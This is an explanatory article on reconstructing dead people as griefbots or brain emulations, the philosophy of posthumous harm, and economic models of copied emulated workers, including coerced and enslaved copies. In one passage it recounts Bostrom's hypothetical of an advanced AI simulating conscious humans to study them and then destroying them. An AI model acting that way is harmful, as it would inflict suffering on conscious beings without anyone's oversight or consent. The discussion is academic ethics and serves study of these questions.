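# Exploitation, coercion and malicious revival of reconstructed dead people

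## What it means to reconstruct a dead person

A reconstruction of a dead person is a computer system that draws on the person's traces to act as them. Traces are the records a person leaves behind, such as messages, posts, recordings, photographs and other people's memories of them. Bereaved relatives, hobbyists and a number of companies already make reconstructions, mostly griefbots (also known as deadbots), which are chatbots or avatars that imitate the dead for family and friends. In 2016, Eugenia Kuyda made an early one from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, follow the practice from there to video avatars that have appeared on American television and in an Arizona court. Some writers on life extension hope that powerful enough computers will one day turn the same traces into a mind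 with experiences of its own.

Someone could use either kind of reconstruction for purposes the dead person would have refused. How much there is to fear depends on the kind.

### A case that exists and a case that does not

Igor Kiriluk was a Russian researcher and transhumanist who organised the first Moscow meetup of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. He died suddenly on 3 September 2022. In January 2026 a developer who had wanted for some time to model a dead person began reconstructing him, and later published an account, *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk*. The developer gathered about 4,000 pages of material: private correspondence, scientific papers, and memories, recordings and photographs supplied by Kiriluk's mother. Commercial language models read from this file before each reply, and a chain of about 25 steps then produces a message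 in Kiriluk's manner and a picture of him in an imaginary garden.

The system costs $110 to $120 a month to run. Someone has to correct its errors by hand every day, and it keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished doctorate. It produced nine articles, two presentations and a seminar plan in its first 22 days, by the count of the coding tool that assembled it. His mother agreed to the project and treats the system as her son.

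Hostile revival is reconstruction by an agent that means to harm the person or is indifferent to their welfare. Alexey Turchin's *You Only Live Twice*, a paper about bringing back the dead by simulating the past, considers the worst form, in which a superintelligent machine revives people and tortures them. No such machine exists. A spiteful person could already build a chatbot of a dead enemy, but nobody can build a reconstruction that would feel anything, and nobody has shown that doing so is possible.

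### Ways to rebuild a person

In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov review the known proposals and conclude that no method of bringing back the actual person is currently possible. Making something that talks like the person is much easier, and language models can already do it.

The easiest way to reconstruct a dead person is to prompt a language model. The builder tells the model to play that person and gives it some facts and samples of the person's writing, and the model replies in character. This can take very little material. Joshua Barbeau used a website called Project December to chat with an imitation of his girlfriend eight years after her death. He started it with a few of her messages and a short introduction, according to Simon-Lawrence (2026) in *His Girlfriend Died. Eight Years Later, An AI Version Of Her Replied*.

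More ambitious builders sort the material first. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) recommends listing the 100 to 500 facts that best predict how the person behaves, such as age, birthplace and mother tongue, and putting the list directly into the prompt. Less important memories go into a separate file that the program searches when it needs them, and old chat logs supply the style. Turchin and Sitelew developed the method for living people, who can correct the answers themselves. When the person is dead, friends and relatives have to judge the likeness, and they may not be judging accuracy at all. A small study described in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) suggests that emotional fit matters more than accuracy to whether a griefbot feels real.

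A builder can go further than prompting and train the model, adjusting its internal parameters with the person's own texts or scenes from their biography until it reproduces their manner without a long prompt. Builders can also put money and labour into the reconstruction's appearance. Reporter.gr's *Ένας νεκρός πατέρας, «ζωντάνεψε» με την ΤΝ*, a Greek account of a *Wall Street Journal* story, describes "RichieBot", for which the owner of a Chicago marketing firm fed 17,500 pages of his late father's papers to Claude, a commercial language model. Nineteen people worked on it for six months, at a cost of $150,000, and added a hologram-like head.

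All of that exists. The next method, which Turchin calls model tweaking, doesn't exist yet because it needs a general model of the human mind whose settings can all still be changed. An advanced AI would choose the model's sex, implant memories, compare its behaviour with the traces the person left, and repeat until the two match. A language model that extends someone's posts produces new data directly from old data, whereas this method would adjust an inner mechanism. Turchin still expects only a rough likeness from it, close to a very advanced chatbot.

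Turchin's *Digital Immortality* (2018) offers two thresholds for how closely a model must match the original to count as the same person. Under the strict threshold, the model must differ by less than a person changes over one night's sleep, which he puts at about 0.1 per cent of personal data, or 99.9 per cent similarity in behaviour. Under the mild one, it may differ as much as a person would after forgetting the past year. Both are rough guesses, and for a dead person nobody could check whether a model meets them beyond what the surviving traces cover, since quite different minds could have left the same emails.

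Turchin proposes simulating a person's whole life when few traces of them survive. An AI would start from the person's DNA and early circumstances, run the life forward, steer it towards known outcomes, such as Homer writing the *Iliad*, and save the state of the mind at the moment of death. He thinks it would be more efficient to simulate all of humanity at once, since any one life involves hundreds or thousands of others, and he estimates that the energy needed could be as much as the output of a star. The simulation would fill gaps in the record at random. For example, if no record shows whether a man's surname was Smith or Simpson, it would pick one and he would grow up with it.

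This method is morally troubling even when its users mean well, because the person must live through every pain again for the result to be exact. Turchin proposes switching off experience during the worst moments and estimating their effects, which makes the copy less faithful.

The remaining method uses the preserved brain itself as the record. A brain emulation is a hypothetical program that reproduces a brain's working from a detailed scan; the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". Making one requires a brain that was frozen or chemically fixed before it decayed. Kiriluk's brain is in cryogenic storage, so in principle a future scanner could scan it. Cremation rules this method out because it destroys the brain and leaves only the traces.

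Work on fruit flies shows how far off reconstructing a person's brain is. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of one fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses (the contacts between neurons). To simulate the brain from this map, a group at Berkeley assumed that every neuron follows the same simple rule, accumulating input until it reaches a threshold, then firing and resetting. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses and used machine learning predictions for its chemical type. The model identified a path from sugar-sensing cells to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, but only some of its predictions were correct when the researchers tested them on live flies.

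In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly and announced that it had "uploaded" the animal. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that only the wiring and contact counts in the Berkeley model were measured, and the rest is assumed. A wiring map omits how strong each signal is and how contacts change with learning, and a person's memories very likely depend on both.

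A newer map from Google Research and the Janelia research campus covers over 166,000 fly neurons, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons (*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025), roughly half a million times as many. The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), projects that the cost of mapping will fall from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030, and gives budget thresholds of $1 billion for a whole mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one.

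Those thresholds look optimistic beside the 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate, cited in Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people proofread the result would cost another $7–21 billion. The cheaper figure presumably relies on machines taking over the proofreading. Besides a map, a simulation also requires recordings of brain activity and a working digital model, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

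### Imitation and conscious reconstruction

An imitation reproduces a person's speech, voice or looks, and the term does not imply that it has experiences. A conscious reconstruction would have experiences and could suffer. On the best available judgement, every chatbot and avatar of the dead now in use is an imitation. Turchin and Sitelew describe a ladder that runs from a chatbot, which copies a style of conversation, through systems that model actions and then thoughts, to a "qualia-bot", which has subjective experience. They are almost certain that present systems feel no pain, although they would like this technology to be a form of survival.

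The words of Kiriluk's imitation can't settle whether it feels anything. One post that the system generated mentions itching legs, blood-sugar spikes and an aching back. According to the system's technical description, a module picks such complaints by weighted chance, and once diabetes has come up, it can't come up again for 25 replies. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggest thinking of language models as actors or authors that can simulate characters. One commenter on the Kiriluk post makes the same point with Balzac, who could drink his coffee and work out his next sentence while describing a character weeping over a dead lover. The commenter adds that training rewards the easiest way to produce the right words, and that actually feeling something is probably not the easiest way.

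The argument gives good reason not to treat a chatbot's complaints as evidence, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot has no experience. The commenter also accepts an awkward consequence: if engineers compressed a brain emulation to make it run faster, they might remove the experience but keep its claims to be conscious. Nobody has a test that would detect this. Turchin and Chernyakov assume that the same computation brings the same experience on any hardware, and they admit that the nature of experience is an unsolved problem. Turchin and Sitelew also warn against settling the question by convenience, since people are tempted to call a reconstruction almost a copy of themselves while it is cheerful and just a program once it seems to be in pain.

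Whether a conscious reconstruction would be the same person as the one who died is a separate question. It could suffer either way.

### Copies, subjective time and suffering risk

A copy is one running instance of a reconstruction or an emulation, and many copies can run from one file. This already happens with imitations, harmlessly as far as anyone knows. Turchin and Sitelew point out that anyone who works on such a model starts and ends many variants of it.

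Subjective time is time as the running mind experiences it. It can differ from clock time because a program can run faster or slower than a brain. Papers on this subject usually treat speed as a source of power. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, for example, raises the concern that uploaded people could think much faster than everyone else. Speed would instead harm a captive, by fitting more captivity into the same clock time. At a thousand times human speed, a year of experience takes less than nine hours, and a thousand copies would together live through a thousand years in that time.

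That multiplication is why the subject touches on suffering risk, or s-risk, the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any so far. Turchin uses the term more loosely, for the extreme and very long torment of people in a simulation, which might mean one victim or billions. He also describes how this could happen without malice. Any real person has far more possible damaged versions than exact ones, so a process that fills gaps in a mind at random would mostly produce damaged minds.

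### Three victims and four uses

Abuse of a reconstruction could wrong the person who died, though philosophers disagree about whether anyone can harm the dead. It could also wrong the reconstruction, if the reconstruction is conscious. Finally, it could hurt the survivors, and this harm is the easiest to establish because they can describe it. Spitale and Germani report that when fans made an avatar of the late singer Qiao Renliang without permission, his parents objected that it "exposed scars".

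The abuses fall into four categories. Labour means getting work or profit out of a reconstruction. Entertainment means having it perform for an audience or for one person's private fantasies. Interrogation means questioning it to learn what the dead person knew or hid. Punishment means making it suffer, out of revenge, as a penalty, or for pleasure.

Any of these can be used to manipulate relatives. Ethicists at the University of Cambridge imagined a service called "MaNana," in which a grandchild makes a deadbot of a grandmother who never consented. Once the free trial ends, the deadbot starts to recommend food deliveries in her voice, using her likeness to sell to her grandchild.

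The uses of a reconstruction differ in how much they need from the technology, and there is less evidence for those that need more. An imitation can already be used to sell things and to perform. Under questioning, it can reveal only what its builders put in or what the model can guess from that. This may still be a lot, since Turchin and Sitelew note that a really faithful model would contain its subject's passwords and details of their tax evasion and sexual history. Punishment in the full sense requires someone who can feel it.

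| Use | Recorded cases, all with imitations | Experiments and surveys | Conscious reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | RichieBot, built partly to impress clients (Reporter.gr); articles in Kiriluk's name | Studies of how reconstructions influence survivors; surveys on consent to reconstruction | Economic models of copied workers |
| Entertainment | Fans' avatar of Qiao Renliang (Spitale and Germani) | Surveys on consent to reconstruction | Argument only |
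| Interrogation | A television interview with the avatar of a school-shooting victim, made by his parents for a campaign and not to extract secrets (Spitale and Germani) | Experiments on predicting a person's answers and recovering private data | Argument only |
| Punishment | None among the cases that Spitale and Germani describe | Surveys of attitudes to endless punishment | Argument only |

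## Arguments about who is wronged when a reconstruction is abused

Survivors can describe what an abuse did to them, but the claim that the dead person or the reconstruction is a victim has to rest on argument.

Suppose a trade unionist dies and his old employer builds a reconstruction of him. The employer has it praise the company in advertisements and falsely confess on video that he took bribes. Out of spite, the employer also makes it suffer, or at least behave as if it suffers.

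### Whether anyone can harm the dead

Epicurus gave the classic argument that the dead cannot be harmed in his *Letter to Menoeceus*. Good and evil require awareness, he wrote, and death ends all awareness. While we exist, our death has not come, and once it has come, we no longer exist. He meant to free his reader from the fear of death, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument, if sound, also applies to everything that happens after death. Anyone who disagrees has to identify who is harmed, what the harm consists of, and when that person suffers it. If Epicurus is right, the advertisement and the confession come too late to harm the unionist, and so does the pain, unless the thing in pain is somehow him.

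Whether he is right depends partly on what makes a life go well or badly. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, so for them nothing after death can be bad for the dead. Desire theorists think it is bad for a person when something he wants fails to happen, whether or not he finds out. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as false belief, are bad for people whatever they want. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, observes that the desire and objective list theories both leave room for harm after death. He has the impression, though, that most people, when asked, deny that it can happen.

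The reply to Epicurus starts from harms that living people never feel. The philosopher Thomas Nagel describes a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. The man never suffers from it, yet it seems a misfortune for him. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977), imagines a libel about himself spreading among hundreds of strangers in a remote part of the country. He suggests that if a living man can be harmed without knowing it, a dead man can be too.

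Feinberg distinguishes the fulfilment of a want from its satisfaction. A want is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about, and satisfaction is the pleasant feeling that normally follows when the person believes it has. The dead can't be satisfied or disappointed, but later events can still fulfil or thwart what they wanted, much as creditors can still claim a dead man's debts from his estate. Interests in a cause, in the welfare of one's children or in a good name can survive their owner in this way, but interests in personal enjoyment or achievement can't.

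The false confession closely resembles one of Feinberg's examples, in which an enemy forges documents after a man's death to convince his widow, children and colleagues that he was an adulterer and a plagiarist. If the unionist spent his life opposing the company, the advertisement works against his cause. An interest in not being in pain, by contrast, concerns one's own experience, so on Feinberg's division it ought to end when the man dies. The employer could still harm him by making a humiliating spectacle of his likeness, but the pain itself would have to be someone else's.

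Feinberg argues mainly from cases about a man who spends thirty years building an institution. In one version it collapses a month before he dies, and his friends hide the news from him. In another it begins to fail a month after his death. Feinberg sees no relevant difference between the two. He then adds a version in which conspirators who had made the man solemn promises ruin the institution after his death by lying about him and revealing his plans. He argues that they have surely betrayed someone, and that it can only be the man himself.

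A dead person no longer exists, so it is hard to say who is wronged when his reconstruction is abused. In 1977 Feinberg answered that the true victims are the person's interests. By 1984 he had withdrawn this because, as Heathwood quotes him, it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right". He instead adopted the view, published by George Pitcher that year, that the victim is the person as he was before he died. Hauskeller's *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017) explains that, on this view, a posthumous event harms a person because it was true during his life that the event was going to happen. Pitcher wrote that if the world blew up during the next president's term, it would already be true that Ronald Reagan was the second-to-last president. Similarly, if an employer makes a video that blackens a dead unionist's name, the video makes it true that the unionist,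 while he was alive, was a man whose name someone would blacken.

Critics of the view that people can be harmed after their death suspect that it requires later acts to affect the past. Walter Ott, in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, compares such harm to reaching back through the decades to hit his great-grandfather on the nose. Hauskeller argues that if the future is open, it is not yet true while a man is alive that an enemy will blacken his name after his death, so the later act would have to change the past. He also thinks the verdict on a life would never be final. If somebody burned a philosopher's masterpiece after his death, a secret copy turned up two hundred years later, and everyone had forgotten it again after a thousand years, his life would turn out bad, then good, then bad.

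Heathwood has a good answer to the objection that later events would have to change the past. Suppose Mia announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If she smokes another in five years, she makes it false that today's was her last, but nobody thinks she has changed the past. In the same way, later events settle whether a desire about the future comes true. The endlessly revised life that Hauskeller describes is still odd, but the oddity is in how we assess a life, and it doesn't justify the employer's conduct.

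Changes of mind raise another problem for the claim that thwarting dead people's wishes harms them. In Richard Brandt's example, his six-year-old son decides that he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If the son has lost the wish by then, missing the ride seems to do him no harm. The dead have lost all their wishes, so perhaps thwarting those does no harm either. Defenders of posthumous harm reply that the boy changed his mind, while the dead lost their wishes only by dying. Heathwood notes that we would still ignore the boy's wish if he had lost it through a blow to the head. Another reply is that people mean their funeral wishes to hold after they have stopped wishing anything. But the boy might also have insisted at six that he wanted the ride even if he later lost interest.

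A conscious reconstruction would make this worse, because it would have its own wishes. Suppose the unionist's reconstruction is happy to advertise for the company. If it really is him, he may simply have changed his mind. If it isn't him, it can agree for itself but can't release anyone from the dead man's wishes. Either way, its agreement means little if the employer chose its tastes, as someone building a willing servant would.

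The desire account also protects only people who had a relevant desire, and most people who have died so far never imagined a chatbot of themselves. The actor Val Kilmer, whose AI-generated likeness will appear in a film he was too ill to shoot, had wanted the part. The Prindle Institute's *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?* therefore finds that he is not harmed on a simple desire theory. It also suggests that if a desire counts only while the person still has it, no dead actor could be harmed.

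Barbara Baum Levenbook argues instead that degradation is bad for a person in itself, regardless of the person's wishes. She starts from the sexual abuse of a woman in a coma and moves on to the abuse of a corpse. Extending this to reconstructions takes a further step, because a chatbot, unlike a corpse, was never the person's body. Many philosophers also doubt that anything can be bad for someone if it has no connection with what he could have cared about.

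Hauskeller argues that the dead can be wronged but not harmed. Harming, he says, is like kicking, which needs someone there to kick, whereas wronging is more like remembering. The employer who breaks a promise to the dead unionist wrongs him without making his life any worse. This is the simplest position, though it may not hold up. *The interests of the dead*, a chapter on the dispute, gives Ernest Partridge's objection that duties to the dead amount to "We owe X to P, and there is no P". If the dead can't be harmed because they no longer exist, a critic can fairly ask how they can be wronged.

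### Whether the reconstruction can be a victim

None of these difficulties arise if the reconstruction feels pain. It exists when the employer hurts it and is aware of being hurt, so it meets every condition Epicurus set for being harmed.

A reconstruction that feels pain can be wronged even if it is a poor likeness. Suppose it gets the unionist's politics wrong and doesn't remember his wife. Those errors bear on who the victim is, but they don't make cruelty to it any more acceptable. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* quotes a supporting principle from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. A companion principle covers differences in how they came into existence. Neither principle makes resemblance to anyone a condition.

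Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious processes inside a computer "mind crime". In *Superintelligence* (2014) he considers an advanced AI that simulates humans in enough detail for them to be conscious, puts them through various situations to study human psychology, and then destroys them. It could do this without malice and without affecting anything outside its own hardware. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics What Duties Do We Owe a Sentient Digital Mind*, an author named Rourke uses the term more broadly, for any abuse or exploitation of conscious AI or digitally mapped human brains.

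Even a kind builder could commit mind crime through reconstruction. If the trial versions in Turchin's model tweaking had experiences, the builder would be making, testing and discarding a being with each failed version. Builders can also have commercial motives. In another Prindle Institute essay, on cryonics, a company revives a frozen customer as an upload running at a thousand times normal speed, so the customer experiences 50,000 years in fifty years of operation. The customer is desperately depressed, but the company forbids its residents to end their lives because their activity makes money.

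The claim that abuse wrongs the reconstruction itself looks weak for today's griefbots, partly because their words are poor evidence of suffering. Pain takes over an animal's attention, changes what it does next and teaches it to avoid the cause. Nothing comparable happens when Kiriluk's imitation mentions an aching back, and the program carries on composing replies. Nothing computes the character's thoughts between messages, and the same model plays thousands of other characters for other customers. Even if the model had experiences, there would be little reason to expect them to match the character's. Someone who bullied a griefbot might then be mistreating the model, whichever dead person it was imitating.

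These points are about how present systems work, and they could stop applying. *Digital Minds*, a survey of research questions, recommends being highly uncertain about whether the designs that produce consciousness will have commercial value. It also notes that influential AI researchers have been trying to build in markers of consciousness, such as a global workspace, which makes information available to many parts of a system at once.

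### "They are torturing me"

People who fear hostile revival usually imagine being tortured themselves, which is different from imagining the torture of a stranger who has their memories. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known thought experiments for distinguishing the two.

In one of Derek Parfit's thought experiments, a scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica, who remembers stepping into the scanner. In a variant, the scanner leaves the original alive, and he can talk to his replica. In a third case, surgeons transplant each half of Parfit's brain into a different body, and two people wake up who both believe they are Parfit. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, we would probably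 say that Parfit had survived. Parfit concludes that both halves surviving can't be as bad as death, so what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, and one person can have it with several successors.

Suppose the employer runs many copies of the unionist and hurts one. If each copy were the unionist, they would all be the same person, which is impossible when one is in agony and another is not. So "they are torturing me" is literally false. If there were only one copy, the sentence might be true. But then the employer could decide whether his victim was the unionist by starting a second copy in another room, and it is hard to believe that this would make the victim's pain matter any less to the unionist.

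Parfit's view avoids that absurdity. If a copy is continuous with the unionist, it has the same relation to him that gives people reason to care about their own future, so while he is alive he can reasonably dread what will happen to any such copy. (Whether identical copies add up to more suffering is a separate dispute.) Philosophers who think a person is a living organism disagree. On their view, the organism died and no program could be him, so he should say "they are torturing someone like me". He still has reason to care, as he would about any victim, and perhaps an additional reason if the copies were made from his own letters.

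Likeness alone doesn't produce continuity. A brain scan would carry memories over from the person who had them, but a reconstruction from traces inherits only what the traces recorded, and its builder invents the rest. If the builder guessed that a man was named Simpson, the reconstruction's memories of growing up as Simpson don't come from the dead man's life. Parfit treats such links as a matter of degree. His rough test for being the same person requires at least half the direct psychological connections that ordinary people have from one day to the next. This is far more lenient than Turchin's 99.9 per cent, but I doubt that a reconstruction from a few thousand pages of letters would pass it.

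### One abuse in four versions

Suppose the employer gets the false confession through a procedure that would hurt anything able to feel. Who has a complaint against him depends on whether the reconstruction is conscious and whether it is continuous with the unionist.

| | Continuous with the unionist | Not continuous with him |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | The employer wrongs the unionist himself, or a successor whose pain he had equal reason to dread, on every theory. Desire theorists add the damage to his name. | The employer wrongs a new being, on every theory. He also wrongs the dead man by lying about him, according to desire theorists and to Hauskeller. |
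| Not conscious | Hedonists find no victim except the survivors. Desire theorists add the dead man, for the lie and for any real secrets the employer extracts. | Hedonists again find only the survivors. Desire theorists and Hauskeller add the dead man, for the lie. Levenbook's view might add his degradation. |

The problem of the missing subject disappears in the top left cell, because a conscious, continuous reconstruction would amount to a man-made afterlife. Heathwood sets the afterlife aside at the start of his chapter because people who went on existing could suffer from later events in the ordinary way. In the top right cell, the victim may sincerely believe that he is the unionist. He would be wrong, but his pain would still be real.

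The bottom left cell may be empty. If a compressed emulation could keep its memories but no longer have experiences, it would belong there. Anyone who thinks a person survives only as a subject of experience will say the unionist has not survived in it. It could still do him more damage than a crude chatbot could, because it would have memories he had shared with nobody, and the public would have better reason to believe its confession.

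On the best available judgement, present griefbots belong in the bottom right cell. With a more advanced system, the employer might not know which row applied. If he mistook a conscious system for a mere program, he would torture someone, whereas treating an unfeeling program gently would only lose him a little time.

### Wrongs that nobody feels

In a version of the unionist case without the pain or the lie about bribes, his likeness simply urges workers to leave the union. Spitale and Germani, citing Lim, call this sort of thing digital "puppetry", in which someone prompts a bot to say what the real person would never have agreed to say. Anyone may criticise the unionist, but the employer is using the trust he earned among the workers against the purpose he earned it for. On Feinberg's account, this thwarts his interests in his cause and in how others think of him, both of which outlive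 him.

Abusing a reconstruction can wrong someone even if the reconstruction feels nothing. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, an essay on Bostrom's website, gives the example of kicking over a pyramid of pebbles, which may wrong the person who stacked it. But that person is alive and can object, unlike the dead.

The objector says that only the living have grounds for complaint. Ott holds that we have duties only to those we can harm or benefit, and that we can do neither to the dead. On his view, the only things wrong with the puppet are that it upsets the widow and misleads the workers. This would also explain why few people would object to a reconstructed Julius Caesar selling salad dressing, even though he didn't consent either.

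Spitale and Germani's suggested safeguards also differ in whom they would protect. A family veto over what the avatar says would protect the relatives. Restricting the avatar to words the dead man actually recorded would give him some protection, even from his relatives, who might be the ones controlling it.

A secret case separates the view that abuse wrongs the dead person from the objector's view that it only offends the living. Suppose the unionist left no family, and the employer runs the puppet alone in his office for his own amusement, then deletes it. Nobody takes offence, because nobody else knows. If this still wrongs the unionist, offence can't be the reason. The objector can answer that the feeling of wrong is a useful habit. Feinberg himself allowed in 1974 that surviving interests might be a kind of fiction, which living people have a real interest in preserving because anyone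 who makes a will or a deathbed request depends on others to honour it. But the employer's secret game doesn't weaken anyone's confidence in wills, so an objector who still condemns it has to say that it reflects badly on the employer but does nothing to the unionist.

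## Economic models of the dead as copied workers

An employer who tortured the unionist's reconstruction out of spite would gain only satisfaction, but he might make money if he put it to work. A small body of economic writing bears on how much. Hanson (2016) gives the fullest account in *The Age of Em*, which assumes that brain emulation becomes cheap and applies standard economics to a world full of emulated workers. He had living volunteers in mind, so his conclusions need some adjusting to fit the dead. They also concern minds that could do any job a person can, and no griefbot can do that.

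### How one worker fills a trade

The book's central argument already appears in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more of her, and the copy would start without her spouse, her job or her belongings. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage would cover some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy began in debt for its own hardware.

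As long as lawyers earn more than that minimum, she has the same reason to agree to be copied again. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, until it reaches her minimum and the copying stops. Even if most emulations refused to copy themselves on these terms, a few willing ones could fill the profession with their copies. Many of the original lawyers would lose their work even though the number of lawyers had risen, and a large share of the new ones would be copies of her.

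The argument also applies to trades in which no emulation is trained. If the wage is high enough to repay the cost of learning the job, someone will lend a copy the money to learn it. Economists call this free entry, meaning that nothing stops newcomers from joining a trade while it is still profitable.

Hanson later gave io9, for *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, a formula for the wage emulations would end up earning. It adds the cost of renting and running the hardware for one brain, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. The training cost per copy falls as the number of copies rises. If training a worker costs $10 million, 1,000 copies must each earn back $10,000, but 25,000 copies need only earn back $400 each.

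In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the hardware cost once about 1,000 people have been scanned and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. Most wages would go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. He compares the people at the head of these clans with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

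The thousand is a guess, and the formula depends on assumptions he states openly, such as competitive markets and light regulation. The inference that cheap copying leads to low wages is much firmer than the numbers. Caplan, his main critic on other points, accepts it. He reported on the blog Econlib that the two of them had nearly agreed that wages for both humans and machines would fall to subsistence, while humans would still consume far more than that from other income.

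### What the owner of a file could earn

Suppose a company holds the only file of a dead tax adviser who has been reconstructed well enough to do her old job. It runs 1,000 unpaid copies of her for 8,000 hours a year each, or 8 million hours in total. Each copy costs $2 an hour to run, and clients pay $50 an hour for its work. The company therefore clears $48 on each hour of work, or $384 million a year.

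It won't stop at 1,000 copies, because another copy costs so little. But more advice on the market lowers the price. Suppose each additional 1,000 copies lowers the hourly price by $2.

| Copies running | Price of an hour | Owner's surplus in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 | $384 million |
| 12,500 | $27 | $2.5 billion |
| 20,000 | $12 | $1.6 billion |
| 25,000 | $2 | Nothing |

A sole owner makes the most profit with 12,500 copies. Another 1,000 would sell 8 million more hours of work, but the price of every hour would fall, leaving the owner $16 million worse off. Hanson suggested a similar limit in 1994, when he wrote that clans might decide centrally how many copies to make so that they could recover the cost of training.

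If a rival gets hold of an equally good adviser, it can charge $26 and take all the clients. The first company can answer with $25, and both have reason to keep cutting until the price is close to $2. By then 25,000 copies are at work, and the companies make almost nothing from them. Under these assumptions, exploiting the dead is most profitable for the owner before rivals arrive, or for as long as the file stays exclusive.

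Free copying doubles the number of copies at work compared with the monopoly, but it doesn't give them better lives. A year has 8,760 hours, so a copy that works 8,000 of them has about two hours a day for everything else. No human mind could keep that up, so an owner would get those hours by starting a rested copy each morning and ending it when it tired. Hanson expects most emulated workers to live like this. He calls such a short-lived copy a "spur" and points out that it needs a third of the hardware of a copy that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen.

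In the example, rest would therefore raise the cost of an hour's work from $2 to $6. An owner who charges $50 an hour would still make $44, but one who charges $2 to compete would lose $4 an hour and soon have to either stop providing rest or close the business. Hanson's partial answer is that a tired copy could retire to a very slow speed instead of ending. Running costs are proportional to speed, so a copy retired to a thousandth of normal speed would cost a fifth of a cent an hour. A decent owner could afford that, though deletion would still cost less.

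### Whether slavery would pay

Hanson thinks that low wages would protect emulations from slavery, at least from slavery for profit. He told io9 that supply and demand determine the price of labour but not whether the workers are slaves or citizens, and that slavery has offered little profit where wages were near subsistence. Hanson's *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* takes its historical argument from the economist Paul Krugman. By 1300 serfdom had withered away in an overcrowded Europe, because a free labourer cost hardly more than his keep. In sixteenth-century Russia, gunpowder opened the steppes to settlement, labour became scarce, and landowners tied peasants to the land to stop them bargaining for more.

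By the same reasoning, a minimum wage meant to protect emulations could encourage people to enslave them. Hanson argues that if a worker costs $10 a year to create and the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to run hidden slaves on secret computers. He would let wages fall instead. A reader of his blog added that where an emulation earns only 0.1 per cent more than its upkeep, watching and punishing it would cost more than the owner could take from it.

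Hanson's own estimate, though, allows for a larger margin. A wage within a factor of four of hardware cost could be as high as $8 an hour in the tax adviser's case. An owner who kept the $6 difference would collect $48 million a year from every 1,000 copies. Competition therefore greatly reduces the profit from slavery but does not necessarily eliminate it.

Bryan Caplan (2016), an economist and colleague of Hanson's, rejects the conclusion for another reason. He thinks a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves, because the first owners would make all the choices. He argues that most people would see emulations as machines and the law would treat them that way, so owners would choose which brains to copy, and the conditions the copies wake up in, out of self-interest alone. Owners could choose docile people, make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel,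 and record what they achieved. They could then threaten every other copy with torture unless it achieved as much.

The test on a few dozen copies is the most original part of Caplan's case. He argues that threats work badly when the master doesn't know what the worker can do. A slave owner who promised to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine-tenths of his workforce. Real slave owners often used milder treatment and small rewards for this reason. Testing copies of one mind, with the same training and the same task, would remove most of the guesswork.

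In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. He calls the fullest use of all three "full control", as practised on galleys and in cotton fields. For work that needed judgement and goodwill, masters historically left slaves more discretion and some of the income, or converted the relationship into a debt. Hanson expects most jobs done by emulated people to be complex, so he argues that full control would usually be inefficient and that debt would bring in nearly as much as slavery without hurting motivation. He grants that full control may still be the most efficient arrangement in some parts of a very large economy.

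Caplan answers that research on motivation covers workers who are free to leave, and employers who hurt such workers would lose them. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't leave, worked in fear of execution, and built a bomb quickly. Hanson had pointed to the poor productivity of Soviet and Nazi slaves, but Caplan says the camps existed to crush enemies and the people running them cared little about output. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson asks who believes that torture would make the few hundred most productive people in the world more productive in the long run. Caplan says he does, if they can't quit. He concedes that the Soviet bomb is only one case. The scientists may also have hurried because they shared their government's fear of a foreign bomb.

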